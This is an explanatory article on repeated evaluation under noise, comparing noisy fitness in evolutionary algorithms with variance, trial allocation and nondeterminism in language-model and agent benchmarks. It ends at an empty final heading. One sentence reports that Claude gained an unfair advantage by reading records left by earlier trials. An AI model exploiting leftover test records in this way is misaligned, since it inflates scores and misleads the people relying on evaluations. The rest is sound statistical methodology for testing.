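# Repeated evaluation under noise in evolutionary search and in AI capability and safety testing

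## Why the same candidate or model scores differently each time

Repeated evaluation means testing the same thing more than once because a single result depends partly on chance. Designers of evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that search for good solutions by random variation and selection, often score each solution with a test whose result changes from one try to the next. Tests of what language models and AI agents can do, or how often they misbehave, vary in much the same way. Every test takes time or money, so repeating one leaves less for testing new solutions or asking new questions.

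### Evolutionary search with a noisy score

Suppose an engineer wants a small robot to walk faster, and a few numbers, such as stride length and step rate, describe its gait. The engineer starts with a population of four random settings, called candidates. The algorithm copies each candidate and changes the copy's numbers slightly at random (mutation). It then times all eight gaits, keeps the fastest four and discards the rest (selection). One round of mutation, testing and selection is a generation, and the algorithm runs for as many generations as the engineer's budget allows. The quantity it tries to maximise, here speed, is called fitness.

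The same gait will not clock the same speed twice. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, write the measured value as

F(x) = f(x) + z

where x is the candidate, f(x) is its true fitness, and z is a random error, drawn afresh at every test, with mean zero and variance σ². Theorists often take z to follow the normal distribution. Because z averages zero, the true fitness is the expected value of the noisy one, the figure on which the average would settle if the tests went on for ever. Testing the same candidate again under fresh randomness is re-evaluation, and each such test is a repeat.

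The error has many sources. A robot's sensors misread distances. A traffic simulation draws random arrivals, so the same signal plan may be tested on light traffic in one run and heavy traffic in the next. A card-playing program gets good and bad deals. Jin and Branke give the example of an algorithm that evolves the structure of neural networks. Training starts from random weights, so the same structure can get quite different scores.

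Rakshit, Konar and Das (2016), in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, describe two mistakes that noisy scores cause in selection. The algorithm may drop a good candidate that had an unlucky test, or keep a poor one that had a lucky test. For example, if two gaits have true speeds of 12 and 11 centimetres per second, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the slower gait comes out ahead 36% of the time after one test each.

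All of this assumes that the error averages zero. If the stopwatch always runs slow, or if the engineer replaces the real robot with a crude formula, the error has a fixed part that repeated tests reproduce rather than average out.

### A benchmark in the same terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items here, with a rule for grading the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 items. Each is a real issue filed against an open-source program, and automated tests check whether the system's change to the code resolves it. A trial is one attempt by one system at one item, and a run is one trial on every item in the set. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for item and "trial" in the same sense.) The system may be a bare language model that answers in text, or an agent, which is a language model in a loop that lets it call tools, read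 the results and act again. The evaluation budget is the total number of trials the tester can pay for.

Let p be the probability that the system solves a given item on a fresh trial. The average of p over all items is the system's true score, which corresponds to true fitness in evolutionary search. A single trial returns 1 or 0. If p is 0.6, the error is +0.4 in 60% of trials and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to zero, as in the formula. Unlike in the textbook case, the variance of this error, p(1 − p), depends on the item. It is largest where the system succeeds half the time and is zero where it always succeeds or always fails. This is the within-item variance. Items also differ in difficulty, and the size of the within-item variance relative to that variation determines whether repeating items or adding new ones is the better use of extra trials.

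In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note that most researchers run an agent once per item and report the share of items it solved. When they ran the same agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens; at zero the decoder always takes the most likely one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that sampling is random but reproducible.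 The decoder produces the same text again if the generator's starting state (the seed), the model, the input and the numerical environment all stay the same.

The last of those conditions is the hardest to meet. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where many testers expect it to be identical, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results differ in the last digit in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, but agree in the 32-bit format FP32. The order of the sums inside a model can change with the number of requests that a processor handles together, or with the number or type of processors. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference in rounding is enough to change which one the model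 picks, and the texts diverge from that point.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Across the twelve combinations, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics exam was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The exam has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

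In everyday use, the hardware stays the same and outputs vary because of other users' traffic. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. In a passage from their post quoted by Willison (2025), they explain that a server groups requests into batches, whose size varies with a load that no single user can see. They reject engineers' usual explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Batch size affects the output because of rounding, so the finding is consistent with that of Yuan and colleagues.

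When He and colleagues switched to routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that such routines slow SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, by about 34% on average. Changing the processor or software version also removes the guarantee of identical output. Few testers need identical text, because eighty different texts may all contain the same answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends comparing task outcomes unless the product or an audit requires identical text.

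Evan Miller also argued in 2024 against using temperature zero at all, and *GYROval* (2026) restates his argument. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. With sampling on, repeats bring the average score on each question close to that chance, and the variance between questions falls towards 1/12. At temperature zero, the model either always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, so the variance is 1/4 and repeats don't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score.

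Agents magnify small differences, because a different word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason and colleagues follow two trials of one agent on an item from Django, a web framework, at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens match. Then the model writes that it will "search for" a piece of code in one trial and "check" the source code in the other. The first wording leads the agent to search a single file and patch the wrong place, so it fails. The second leads it to search the whole directory, and it solves the item.

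An agent's environment also varies. Hydari and Iqbal note that no seed can keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. In Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, nine tasks in version 2.0 relied on outside software that changed after the benchmark's release. Machine resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on the same benchmark between the setups with the most and least resources. A timeout on a busy machine can affect one trial but not the next, whereas a changed software package shifts every later trial in the same direction, so a tester who does all the repeats on one afternoon will not notice it.

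A second language model usually grades open-ended answers, and this judge has the same sources of randomness as the system it grades. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges the same answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate (the share of verdicts that changed) of 4.9%. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a tester cannot assume that one judge's noise figure applies to another.

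In some benchmarks a language model also plays the user. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's variation from that of the agent and simulated user in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of this kind from Apple. They tested two agents. Grading the same recorded trials three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, while three complete reruns, with fresh agent and user behaviour, gave 1.21 and 0.70. For the second agent, the judge alone seems to vary more than the whole process that includes it. This is hardly possible, and mostly reflects how imprecisely three runs estimate a standard deviation.

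### What averaging buys

Repeats help because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a tester makes m independent trials, each with variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the outcomes has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m to get the average divides its variance by m², which leaves σ²/m. The standard deviation of the average, known as its standard error, is the square root of that:

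standard error = σ/√m

To halve the error, the tester has to quadruple the number of trials.

Consider an agent that solves a certain item 60% of the time. The standard deviation of one trial is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49.

| Trials | Standard error of the success rate | Chance of missing the true 60% by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 100% |
| 4 | 24 points | 31% |
| 16 | 12 points | 12% |

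If the true success rate is 50%, a single trial gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, which is off by 50 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, so it falls from 50 points with one trial to 25 with four, 12.5 with 16, and about 6 with 64.

The rule holds only for independent trials. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together, and describes cases in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier trials. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of the sixteen trials would raise the standard error from 12 points to 19, and no number of further trials would bring it below 15.

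Jin and Branke sort the ways of handling noise in evolutionary search into three classes. The first is evaluating each candidate several times. The second is using a larger population, in which similar candidates make up for one another's errors. The third is changing the selection rule, for example by accepting a new candidate only if it beats its parent by a set margin. Rakshit and colleagues keep these classes and add two more: better ways than a plain average to estimate fitness from repeated evaluations, and search steps that adapt to the noise.

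### Estimating, choosing and bounding

The number of trials needed depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who wants to publish a success rate needs a small standard error, and can use the square-root law to calculate how many trials that takes. For the 60% agent on its one item, a standard error of 5 points takes 96 trials and one of 2.5 points takes 384.

Choosing between candidates can take far fewer tests or far more, depending on the gap between them, because only their order matters. With the two gaits from earlier, four tests each reduce the chance of picking the slower one from 36% to 24%, and sixteen tests each reduce it to 8%. If the true speeds differed by 6 centimetres per second instead of 1, a single test of each would pick the slower one only 2% of the time. An evolutionary algorithm can also tolerate some wrong choices, since a later generation may correct them,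 but a company that picks one model to deploy may not get a chance to correct its choice.

Safety testers often have a third aim, to show that some failure is rare. Suppose an agent must not delete a user's files in more than one session in 1,000, and a tester runs 100 sessions and sees no deletions. An agent exactly at the limit would pass this test 90% of the time, but an agent ten times worse, with one deletion per 100 sessions, would still pass 37% of the time. The standard error doesn't help here, because when no failures are observed, the measured spread is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it.

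## More repeats, or more candidates and items

A tester who can run 400 trials can ask a model 400 questions once each or 100 questions four times each. The designer of an evolutionary algorithm likewise chooses between testing many candidates once and testing fewer candidates several times. When the aim is to estimate an average, the same formula applies to both choices. It implies that adding questions or candidates is generally better than adding repeats, with exceptions that depend on the resources each new item requires and on what the average is meant to describe.

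### The error of an average has two parts

Suppose the engineer with the walking robot wants to know whether long strides are a good idea in general. Long-stride gaits differ in speed because step rate and the other settings matter too. Let their true speeds have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per second and the timing error a standard deviation of 2, as before. The engineer picks r long-stride gaits at random, times each one m times and averages all the timings.

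This average can be wrong because the engineer happened to pick fast gaits, and it can be wrong because the timings were lucky. Write σ_b² for the variance of true speed between gaits, and σ_w² for the variance of repeated timings within one gait (or the average of these variances, if some gaits are noisier than others). Averaging m timings reduces the noise in one gait's result to σ_w²/m. The noise averages zero whichever gait the engineer picked, so it is uncorrelated with the gait's true speed and the two variances add. The result for a randomly picked gait therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Averaging over r gaits, picked independently, divides this by r:

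variance of the average = σ_b²/r + σ_w²/(rm)

Timing eight gaits once each gives a standard error of √(9/8 + 4/8), or 1.3 centimetres per second. Timing two gaits four times each also takes eight timings, but gives a standard error of √(9/2 + 4/8), or 2.2 centimetres per second.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same expression for a benchmark. He treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions, because testers usually care about the underlying skill rather than those particular questions. The score on each question is its expected value plus an error with mean zero, and averaging K answers per question divides the variance of that error by K. The symbols correspond as follows.

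| | Evolutionary search | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average to estimate | true fitness of a group of candidates | expected score over a population of items |
| Number drawn | r candidates | n items |
| Repeats of each | m tests | K trials |
| σ_b² | variance of true fitness within the group | between-item variance |
| σ_w² | average variance of repeated tests | within-item variance |
| Variance of the average | σ_b²/r + σ_w²/(rm) | σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK) |

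If the total number of trials is fixed at B = nK, the variance becomes σ_b²/n + σ_w²/B. The second term, which comes from trial-to-trial noise, is the same however the tester divides the trials among items. The first term shrinks as n grows, so every trial should go to a new item as long as new items are available at no extra cost.

### What this means for a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that also recombines parts of two parents. Selection has much the same effect as calculating the average speed of long-stride gaits, although the algorithm never does this calculation. If the long-stride gaits in the population tend to score higher, more of them survive and long strides become more common. A lucky test for one gait does little damage when an unlucky test for a similar one offsets it.

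Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, studied how a genetic algorithm should divide its effort between evaluating each candidate accurately and evaluating more candidates in each generation. Their theoretical analysis showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient. They supported it with a case study in image registration, the task of finding the transformation that aligns one picture with another. A program can evaluate an alignment by comparing a random sample of pixels instead of all of them. A full comparison of two images of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 pixel comparisons, enough to evaluate 100 different alignments on 100 pixels each.

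Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette say their result holds "in some cases". This qualification matters because the variance formula describes the average of a group, while a search algorithm's progress also depends on which individuals it keeps. Jin and Branke found that studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether to add samples or candidates. A larger population was better than more samples per candidate for the 1988 genetic algorithm. Hans-Georg Beyer showed that more samples were better than more offspring for an evolution strategy (a related algorithm that usually works on lists of real numbers) on a simple bowl-shaped test function.

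How much noise matters depends partly on the selection method. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy fitness evaluation in genetic algorithms and the dynamics of learning*, analysed Boltzmann selection, under which a candidate's expected number of copies grows exponentially with its score. With normally distributed noise and an infinite population, the noise has no effect. Lucky and unlucky tests change how many copies individual candidates get, but they multiply the average for every level of true fitness by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same. In a finite population, noise can change these proportions. Picking a single winner also differs from estimating an average, because one lucky score can decide the outcome.

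### Dividing 400 trials

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success on a question, p, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12. The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. The trial-to-trial variance is thus twice the variance in difficulty, which should favour repeats. Putting these values into the formula gives the following standard errors for 400 trials.

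| Items | Trials per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 9.4 points |

Repeats do help if the number of items stays the same and the total number of trials grows. In Miller's example, compared with one trial per item, two trials remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and six remove five-ninths. The limit is two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of items. With 100 items, the standard error is 5 points at one trial per item, and more repeats cannot bring it below 2.9. Running 300 items once each also gives a standard error of 2.9 points.

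The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the split as a single number:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 when every item always gives the same result, and 0 when all items are equally hard and only chance separates the outcomes. In the uniform example it is 1/3. With K trials per item, the variance of the average is [ICC + (1 − ICC)/K] times its value for a single run, so unlimited repeats would reduce it to ICC times the single-run value.

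Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the ICC alongside accuracy when testing agents. They also recommend using as many items as possible and adding trials per item only when the items run out. In their example, between-item variance is five times the within-item variance and the budget is 400 trials. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

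They illustrate the value of the ICC with two evaluations in which an agent scores 73%, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30, and they class anything below 0.5 as poor reliability. That label suits the result on a single question, which a second trial may well reverse, but it is misleading for the average score. When outcomes are right or wrong, the variance between questions and the variance between trials of the same question always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score. One run on 100 questions from a wider population therefore has a standard error of 4.4 points at either ICC. Unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error to 3.6 points at an ICC of 0.66 and to 2.4 points at 0.30, so repeats can help more when the agent is less consistent.

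On real benchmarks, differences between items often account for more of the variance than in the uniform example. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) put the share at about 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With the total number of model calls fixed, making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation that added items first. The formula predicts an increase of about this size, because making every call three times leaves enough calls for only a third of the items. If items dominate the variance, having a third of the items multiplies the standard error by nearly √3, or 1.7.

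When items are repeated, the correct way to calculate the standard error is to average the trials of each item, take the standard deviation of those n averages, and divide it by √n. Pooling all the answers and treating them as independent gives √(μ(1 − μ)/(nK)) instead. In the table above, that formula would give 2.5 points on every row, including the last, where the true figure is 9.4. Miller warns against pooling for this reason. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although it contradicts the variance split they give a few pages later.

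### When a new item costs more than a new trial

All of this assumes that a trial on a new item requires no more resources than another trial on an old one. That is true of a benchmark with thousands of unused questions, but not when someone has to write each item, check that it has a correct answer and build an automatic grader for it.

Let each item cost c to obtain and each trial cost t. One item with K trials then costs c + Kt, and a budget of M buys M/(c + Kt) items. The variance of the average is

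(σ_b² + σ_w²/K)(c + Kt)/M

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only σ_b²tK and σ_w²c/K depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

best K = √((c/t) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

The best number of repeats, K, thus grows only with the square root of an item's price. Suppose a trial costs $1, an item costs $50, and difficulty is uniformly distributed across items, so that σ_w²/σ_b² is 2. The best K is then √100, or 10. With a budget of $6,000, the choices of K compare as follows.

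| Trials per item | Items the budget buys | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 109 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 85 | 3.3 points |

Running each item only once is wasteful here, because after paying $50 for an item the tester learns almost nothing from it. Any number of trials per item from 5 to 20 works about equally well, which helps because few testers know the two variances or the costs precisely.

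Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived the same formula and measured its inputs. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems from LeetCode, a website of automatically judged programming exercises. The problems were recent, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The within-item variance was about 0.28 times the between-item variance. Repeats are therefore worthwhile only when adding a problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 trials, and five runs per problem are optimal only when it uses as much as about 88 trials. Here too, the width of the interval changed little near the optimum. If adding a problem used ten times as much of the budget as that, staying at five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than the optimal number of runs would. If it used a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

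Repeating runs could add little precision on this benchmark. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model had 80% of the problems that it either solved in all five runs or failed in all five, so there was little noise to average away. However, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many testers use. They caution that the variance within items would probably be larger at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty.

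Their main reason for repeating is that a single run per item cannot separate the two variances, because a solved problem may be one that the model always solves or one that it solves half the time. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per item. The variance between runs of the same item estimates σ_w², and the variance of the item averages, minus σ_w²/K, estimates σ_b².

Without that subtraction, noise in item averages based on a few trials makes the items look more different than they are. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print for between-item variance omits it, and with two trials per item this would turn a true ICC of 0.30 into about 0.48. On their hardest set of questions, the ICC they report for one model fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64. The missing subtraction would account for most of that fall, which they attribute to regression to the mean.

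In evolutionary search, c is the cost of producing a candidate. It is close to zero when producing a candidate only means changing a few numbers in a gait. When each candidate is a robot that someone has to build, or a long program that a language model has to write, c may be much larger than the cost of testing the candidate. Testing each candidate several times then makes sense, even for estimating the average of a group.

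### The listed items, or all items like them

The case for new items also rests on Miller's assumption that the benchmark is a sample from a larger population. That assumption doesn't hold if, for example, a company wants to know how often an agent completes the 100 procedures its staff carry out every day. Those 100 items are the whole population, so there is no sampling error from the choice of items.

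Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is the expected score on a fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is the expected score on all potential items similar to them. The best estimate can be the same for both, but the error is different. If the tester runs every item, between-item variance doesn't contribute to the error in benchmark accuracy, which leaves a variance of σ_w²/(nK). Every repeat then reduces the error, which can get as close to zero as the budget allows. With 100 items and uniform difficulty, the two standard errors are as follows.

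| Trials per item | For the 100 listed items | For the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.9 points |

GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the LeetCode trials that Zhou and colleagues ran with their more detailed prompt. The 95% confidence interval was 4.1 points wide for those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for problems of that kind in general. Pooling all 495 answers gave an interval 8.6 points wide, which is about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for problems of that kind in general.

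NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that two ranked models may differ significantly on a benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. Evaluators therefore have to make clear which comparison they are reporting. The summary adds that they often want to draw conclusions about the wider population. Most uses of a benchmark score require such conclusions, since people usually buy a programming assistant to solve problems beyond a benchmark's 99 known exercises.

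Keller and colleagues also show that a statistical model can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The added precision comes from assumptions about how scores depend on ability and difficulty, so the narrower intervals are no improvement if those assumptions are badly wrong.

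Even when the list of items is fixed, it is better to run every item once before repeating any. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses the case where a tester wants the average for a whole benchmark but runs only a random part of it. Differences between items then add to the error again, because the part chosen may be easier than the whole. Suppose the list has 400 items, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tester can run 400 trials. Running every item once gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the list's average. Running a random 100 items four times each gives 3.2 points, even after correcting for the sample being a quarter of the list.

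The same work describes an exception to spreading trials as thinly as possible. It arises when the goal is to estimate the average of a quantity that is not itself a simple average of trials, and part of the noise in each item's estimate falls with the square of the number of repeats. Squaring a noisy average, for example, produces noise of this kind. Repeats then reduce the total error even at a fixed budget, and the best plan lies between one trial on every item and many trials on a few.

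Testers can also use repeats to estimate how much uncertainty is left. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them, and set the width of the confidence interval by how much runs of the same task disagree. If the repeats agree, the interval can be narrower at the same level of confidence. They compared this plan with random sampling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Their plan gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of the 16, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

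### When the items run out

Many benchmarks are small. The AIME benchmark, for example, has 30 problems, which come from the two AIME mathematics exams of a single year. If a model's chances of solving the problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, one run would estimate its general ability on such problems with a standard error of 9.1 points. Once a tester has used all 30 problems, repeating them is the only way to reduce this error with the benchmark. Four runs would usefully reduce it to 6.5 points, but no number of runs would bring it below 5.3, because 30 problems are too few to represent all the problems that the exams could have contained.

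Writing variants of existing items eases this limit less than the number of new items suggests, because the formula assumes that the tester draws each item independently. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French is likely to fail it in German too, so the ten versions behave partly like ten repeats of one item. For one Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.86 points if the 2,500 questions counted as independent and 1.62 points once Miller allowed for the grouping. On DROP, where 9,622 questions refer to 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one.

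Testing new wordings of a prompt may be a better use of spare trials than repeating the same one. The MMLU study's planned allocation added new wordings rather than repeats once it had used all 200 items. A model's score can depend on how the tester phrases the instructions, and repeating one wording doesn't average out that effect.

Some tests can get the benefit of unlimited repeats from a single call. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with one token, the tester can use the probability the model gives to the correct token as the score. If that probability is 0.7, the average score over many sampled answers would also approach 0.7. In the uniform example, this removes two-thirds of the variance, which is the most that any number of repeats could remove. This method doesn't work for agents or for models that reason in text before answering, because the chance of success then depends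 on too many possible paths to add up.

### Why not lower the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. Doing so removes most of the variation between trials in any kind of test, but in his true-or-false example, described earlier, it moves the variation from within items to between them, where repeats cannot reduce it.

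This triples the between-item variance. On 100 items, a single run has a standard error of 5 points at either setting. Repeating the items with sampling on can lower the error toward 2.9 points, but repeats at temperature zero leave it at 5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In another of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on each question is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The expected score is 66.7% with sampling and 75% at temperature zero, because the model now always answers correctly wherever it used to be right more than half the time. The between-item variance grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. A single run on 100 items becomes slightly more precise, with a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 4.7, but it estimates a score 8.3 points higher than that of the model as its users would run it.

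## When re-evaluation helps a simple evolutionary algorithm and when it harms

An algorithm that keeps a single candidate has no similar ones to offset a lucky or unlucky test, so one wrong comparison can make it discard the best solution it has found. Theorists study this case because it is simple enough for exact proofs about when re-evaluation helps. They have proved that re-evaluation makes an otherwise infeasible search feasible on some tasks, but that the same algorithm does far better on others if it never tests a candidate twice.

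### One parent, one offspring

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm searches for the best string of n bits. It starts from a random string, called the parent. In each generation it copies the parent and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n (one bit on average). It then scores the new string, called the offspring. The offspring replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

Most of the proofs use two test functions. OneMax counts the ones in the string, and LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero. The string 11010 scores 3 on OneMax and 2 on LeadingOnes, while 11111 scores the maximum of 5 on both. Each bit contributes separately to OneMax. LeadingOnes represents problems where a solution has to be built in a fixed order, so flipping one bit can change the score a lot. Flipping the third bit of 11010 raises its LeadingOnes score from 2 to 4, and flipping the first bit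 lowers it to 0.

The running time is the expected number of evaluations before the algorithm first holds the best string. It is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. With 100 bits, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more evaluations than any computer could carry out. Without noise, the running time is polynomial on both functions, of order n log n on OneMax and about 0.86n² on LeadingOnes.

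Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann (2018), in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, distinguish two kinds of noise. Posterior noise adds a random amount to the finished score, like the timing error of the walking robot. With prior noise, the evaluator scores an altered copy of the candidate, and the candidate itself stays the same. The simplest version is one-bit noise, in which the evaluator misreads one randomly chosen bit with probability q, the noise rate. When this happens to 11010 on LeadingOnes, five readings are equally likely.

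| Misread bit | String the evaluator scores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01010 | 0 |
| 2 | 10010 | 1 |
| 3 | 11110 | 4 |
| 4 | 11000 | 2 |
| 5 | 11011 | 2 |

These scores average 1.8, while the true score is 2. Unlike the timing error, this error does not average to zero. That does no harm as long as better strings still have higher averages.

### From exponential to polynomial and back

Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, studied a (1+1) algorithm that runs m new tests on both the parent and the offspring in every generation and compares their averages. They set the noise rate to 1, so every test misreads exactly one bit. On LeadingOnes, the running time depends on m as follows.

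| Tests of each string per comparison | Running time |
|---|---|
| 1 | exponential |
| (4/15)n⁴ log n | polynomial |
| n⁵ or more | exponential |

With one test per string, a parent with a long run of leading ones gets a very low score whenever the evaluator misreads one of its first bits, and a damaged offspring can then replace it. Averaging repeated tests prevents this, but the averages of two strings may differ by only 1/n, while single readings range from 0 to n. By the square-root law, reducing an error of order n to order 1/n takes about n⁴ tests. For 100 bits, the number in the table exceeds 100 million tests of each string per comparison. A polynomial running time can therefore still be too long to be useful.

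The return to exponential time has a different cause. If every test misreads one bit, the perfect string can never get a perfect score. Depending on which bit is misread, 11111 scores 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, an average of 2.0. The string 11110 scores 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5, an average of 2.2, because misreading its last bit makes it look like the perfect string. The string 11101 also averages 2.2. With n bits, the best string averages 1/n less than these two neighbours.

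With a moderate number of tests, there is enough random error for the best string to win a comparison occasionally. With n⁵ tests, its chance of beating either neighbour is at most e^(−n/2). An algorithm that holds 11…10 produces the best string about once every 2.7n generations, but almost always rejects it. Qian and colleagues prove only that a run gets stuck this way with probability roughly 1/(n + 1) or more. That is enough to make the running time exponential, because the running time is an average over all runs.

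At a noise rate of q, the best string's average exceeds that of 11…10 by 1 − q − q/n, so the order is wrong only if q is greater than n/(n + 1). For 100 bits, this means that the evaluator misreads more than 99% of tests. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (Sudholt, 2018) mostly leaves out noise rates above one half because they can produce such counterintuitive effects. On OneMax, the problem does not arise even at a rate of 1, because a string with f ones has an average reading of q + f(1 − 2q/n), which rises with f whenever there are more than two bits. Extra tests on OneMax therefore make the comparison more accurate, and their only drawback is the time they take.

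The example still shows that repeats only make the estimate of each candidate's average more accurate. If the worse candidate has the better average, more repeats make the algorithm more likely to choose it.

### Cases where no fixed number of repeats works

Qian and colleagues also constructed noise that makes averaging useless. In one version of OneMax, a string with f ones gets its true score f half the time and 2n − f the other half, so every string has an average score of n. However many evaluations the algorithm averages, it accepts a worse offspring at least half the time. It therefore searches at random, and its running time is exponential.

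Keeping more parents solves this problem, even if each string is tested only once per generation. The algorithm holds a population, creates one offspring at a time and drops whichever string scores worst. If one string is truly the best, the algorithm can lose it only if all the others get falsely high scores in the same generation, and each additional parent halves the chance of that. Qian and colleagues prove that 3 log n parents are enough for a running time of order n log³ n. For 100 bits that is about 20 parents, and the chance of losing the best string in a given generation is at most about 1 in 500,000. With a population whose size doesn't grow with n, the algorithm still takes exponential time.

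In a second version, the false score is −f and all averages are zero. Creating many offspring from one parent and keeping the highest scorer helps here. A sizeable fraction of the offspring will be as good as the parent, some because they are exact copies. The algorithm moves to a worse solution only if the parent and all of these offspring receive the false score. With 8 log n offspring per generation, the running time is of order n log² n.

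The third construction defeats both populations and fixed numbers of tests. Its noise changes as the search gets close to the best string:

- When between 1% and 2% of the bits are zeros, better strings have slightly higher averages, but single readings vary so widely that only a very large number of tests can show the difference.
- When between 0.5% and 1% are zeros, a better string wins nearly every single comparison. One reading in n is enormous, however, and larger for worse strings, which is enough to give the worse string the higher average.

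With a fixed number of tests per string, the algorithm gets stuck in the first range if that number is at most n⁴/400 and in the second if it is larger. An adaptive rule gets through both ranges in polynomial time. It tests each string once and accepts that comparison if the two scores differ by at least 3n but less than n⁴. Otherwise it tests both strings n⁵ times and compares the averages. This proves that an adaptive number of tests can succeed where every fixed number fails. It doesn't supply a rule for practice, because the two thresholds fit this particular noise and nobody could have chosen them without knowing the noise in advance.

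### How many repeats when the error averages zero

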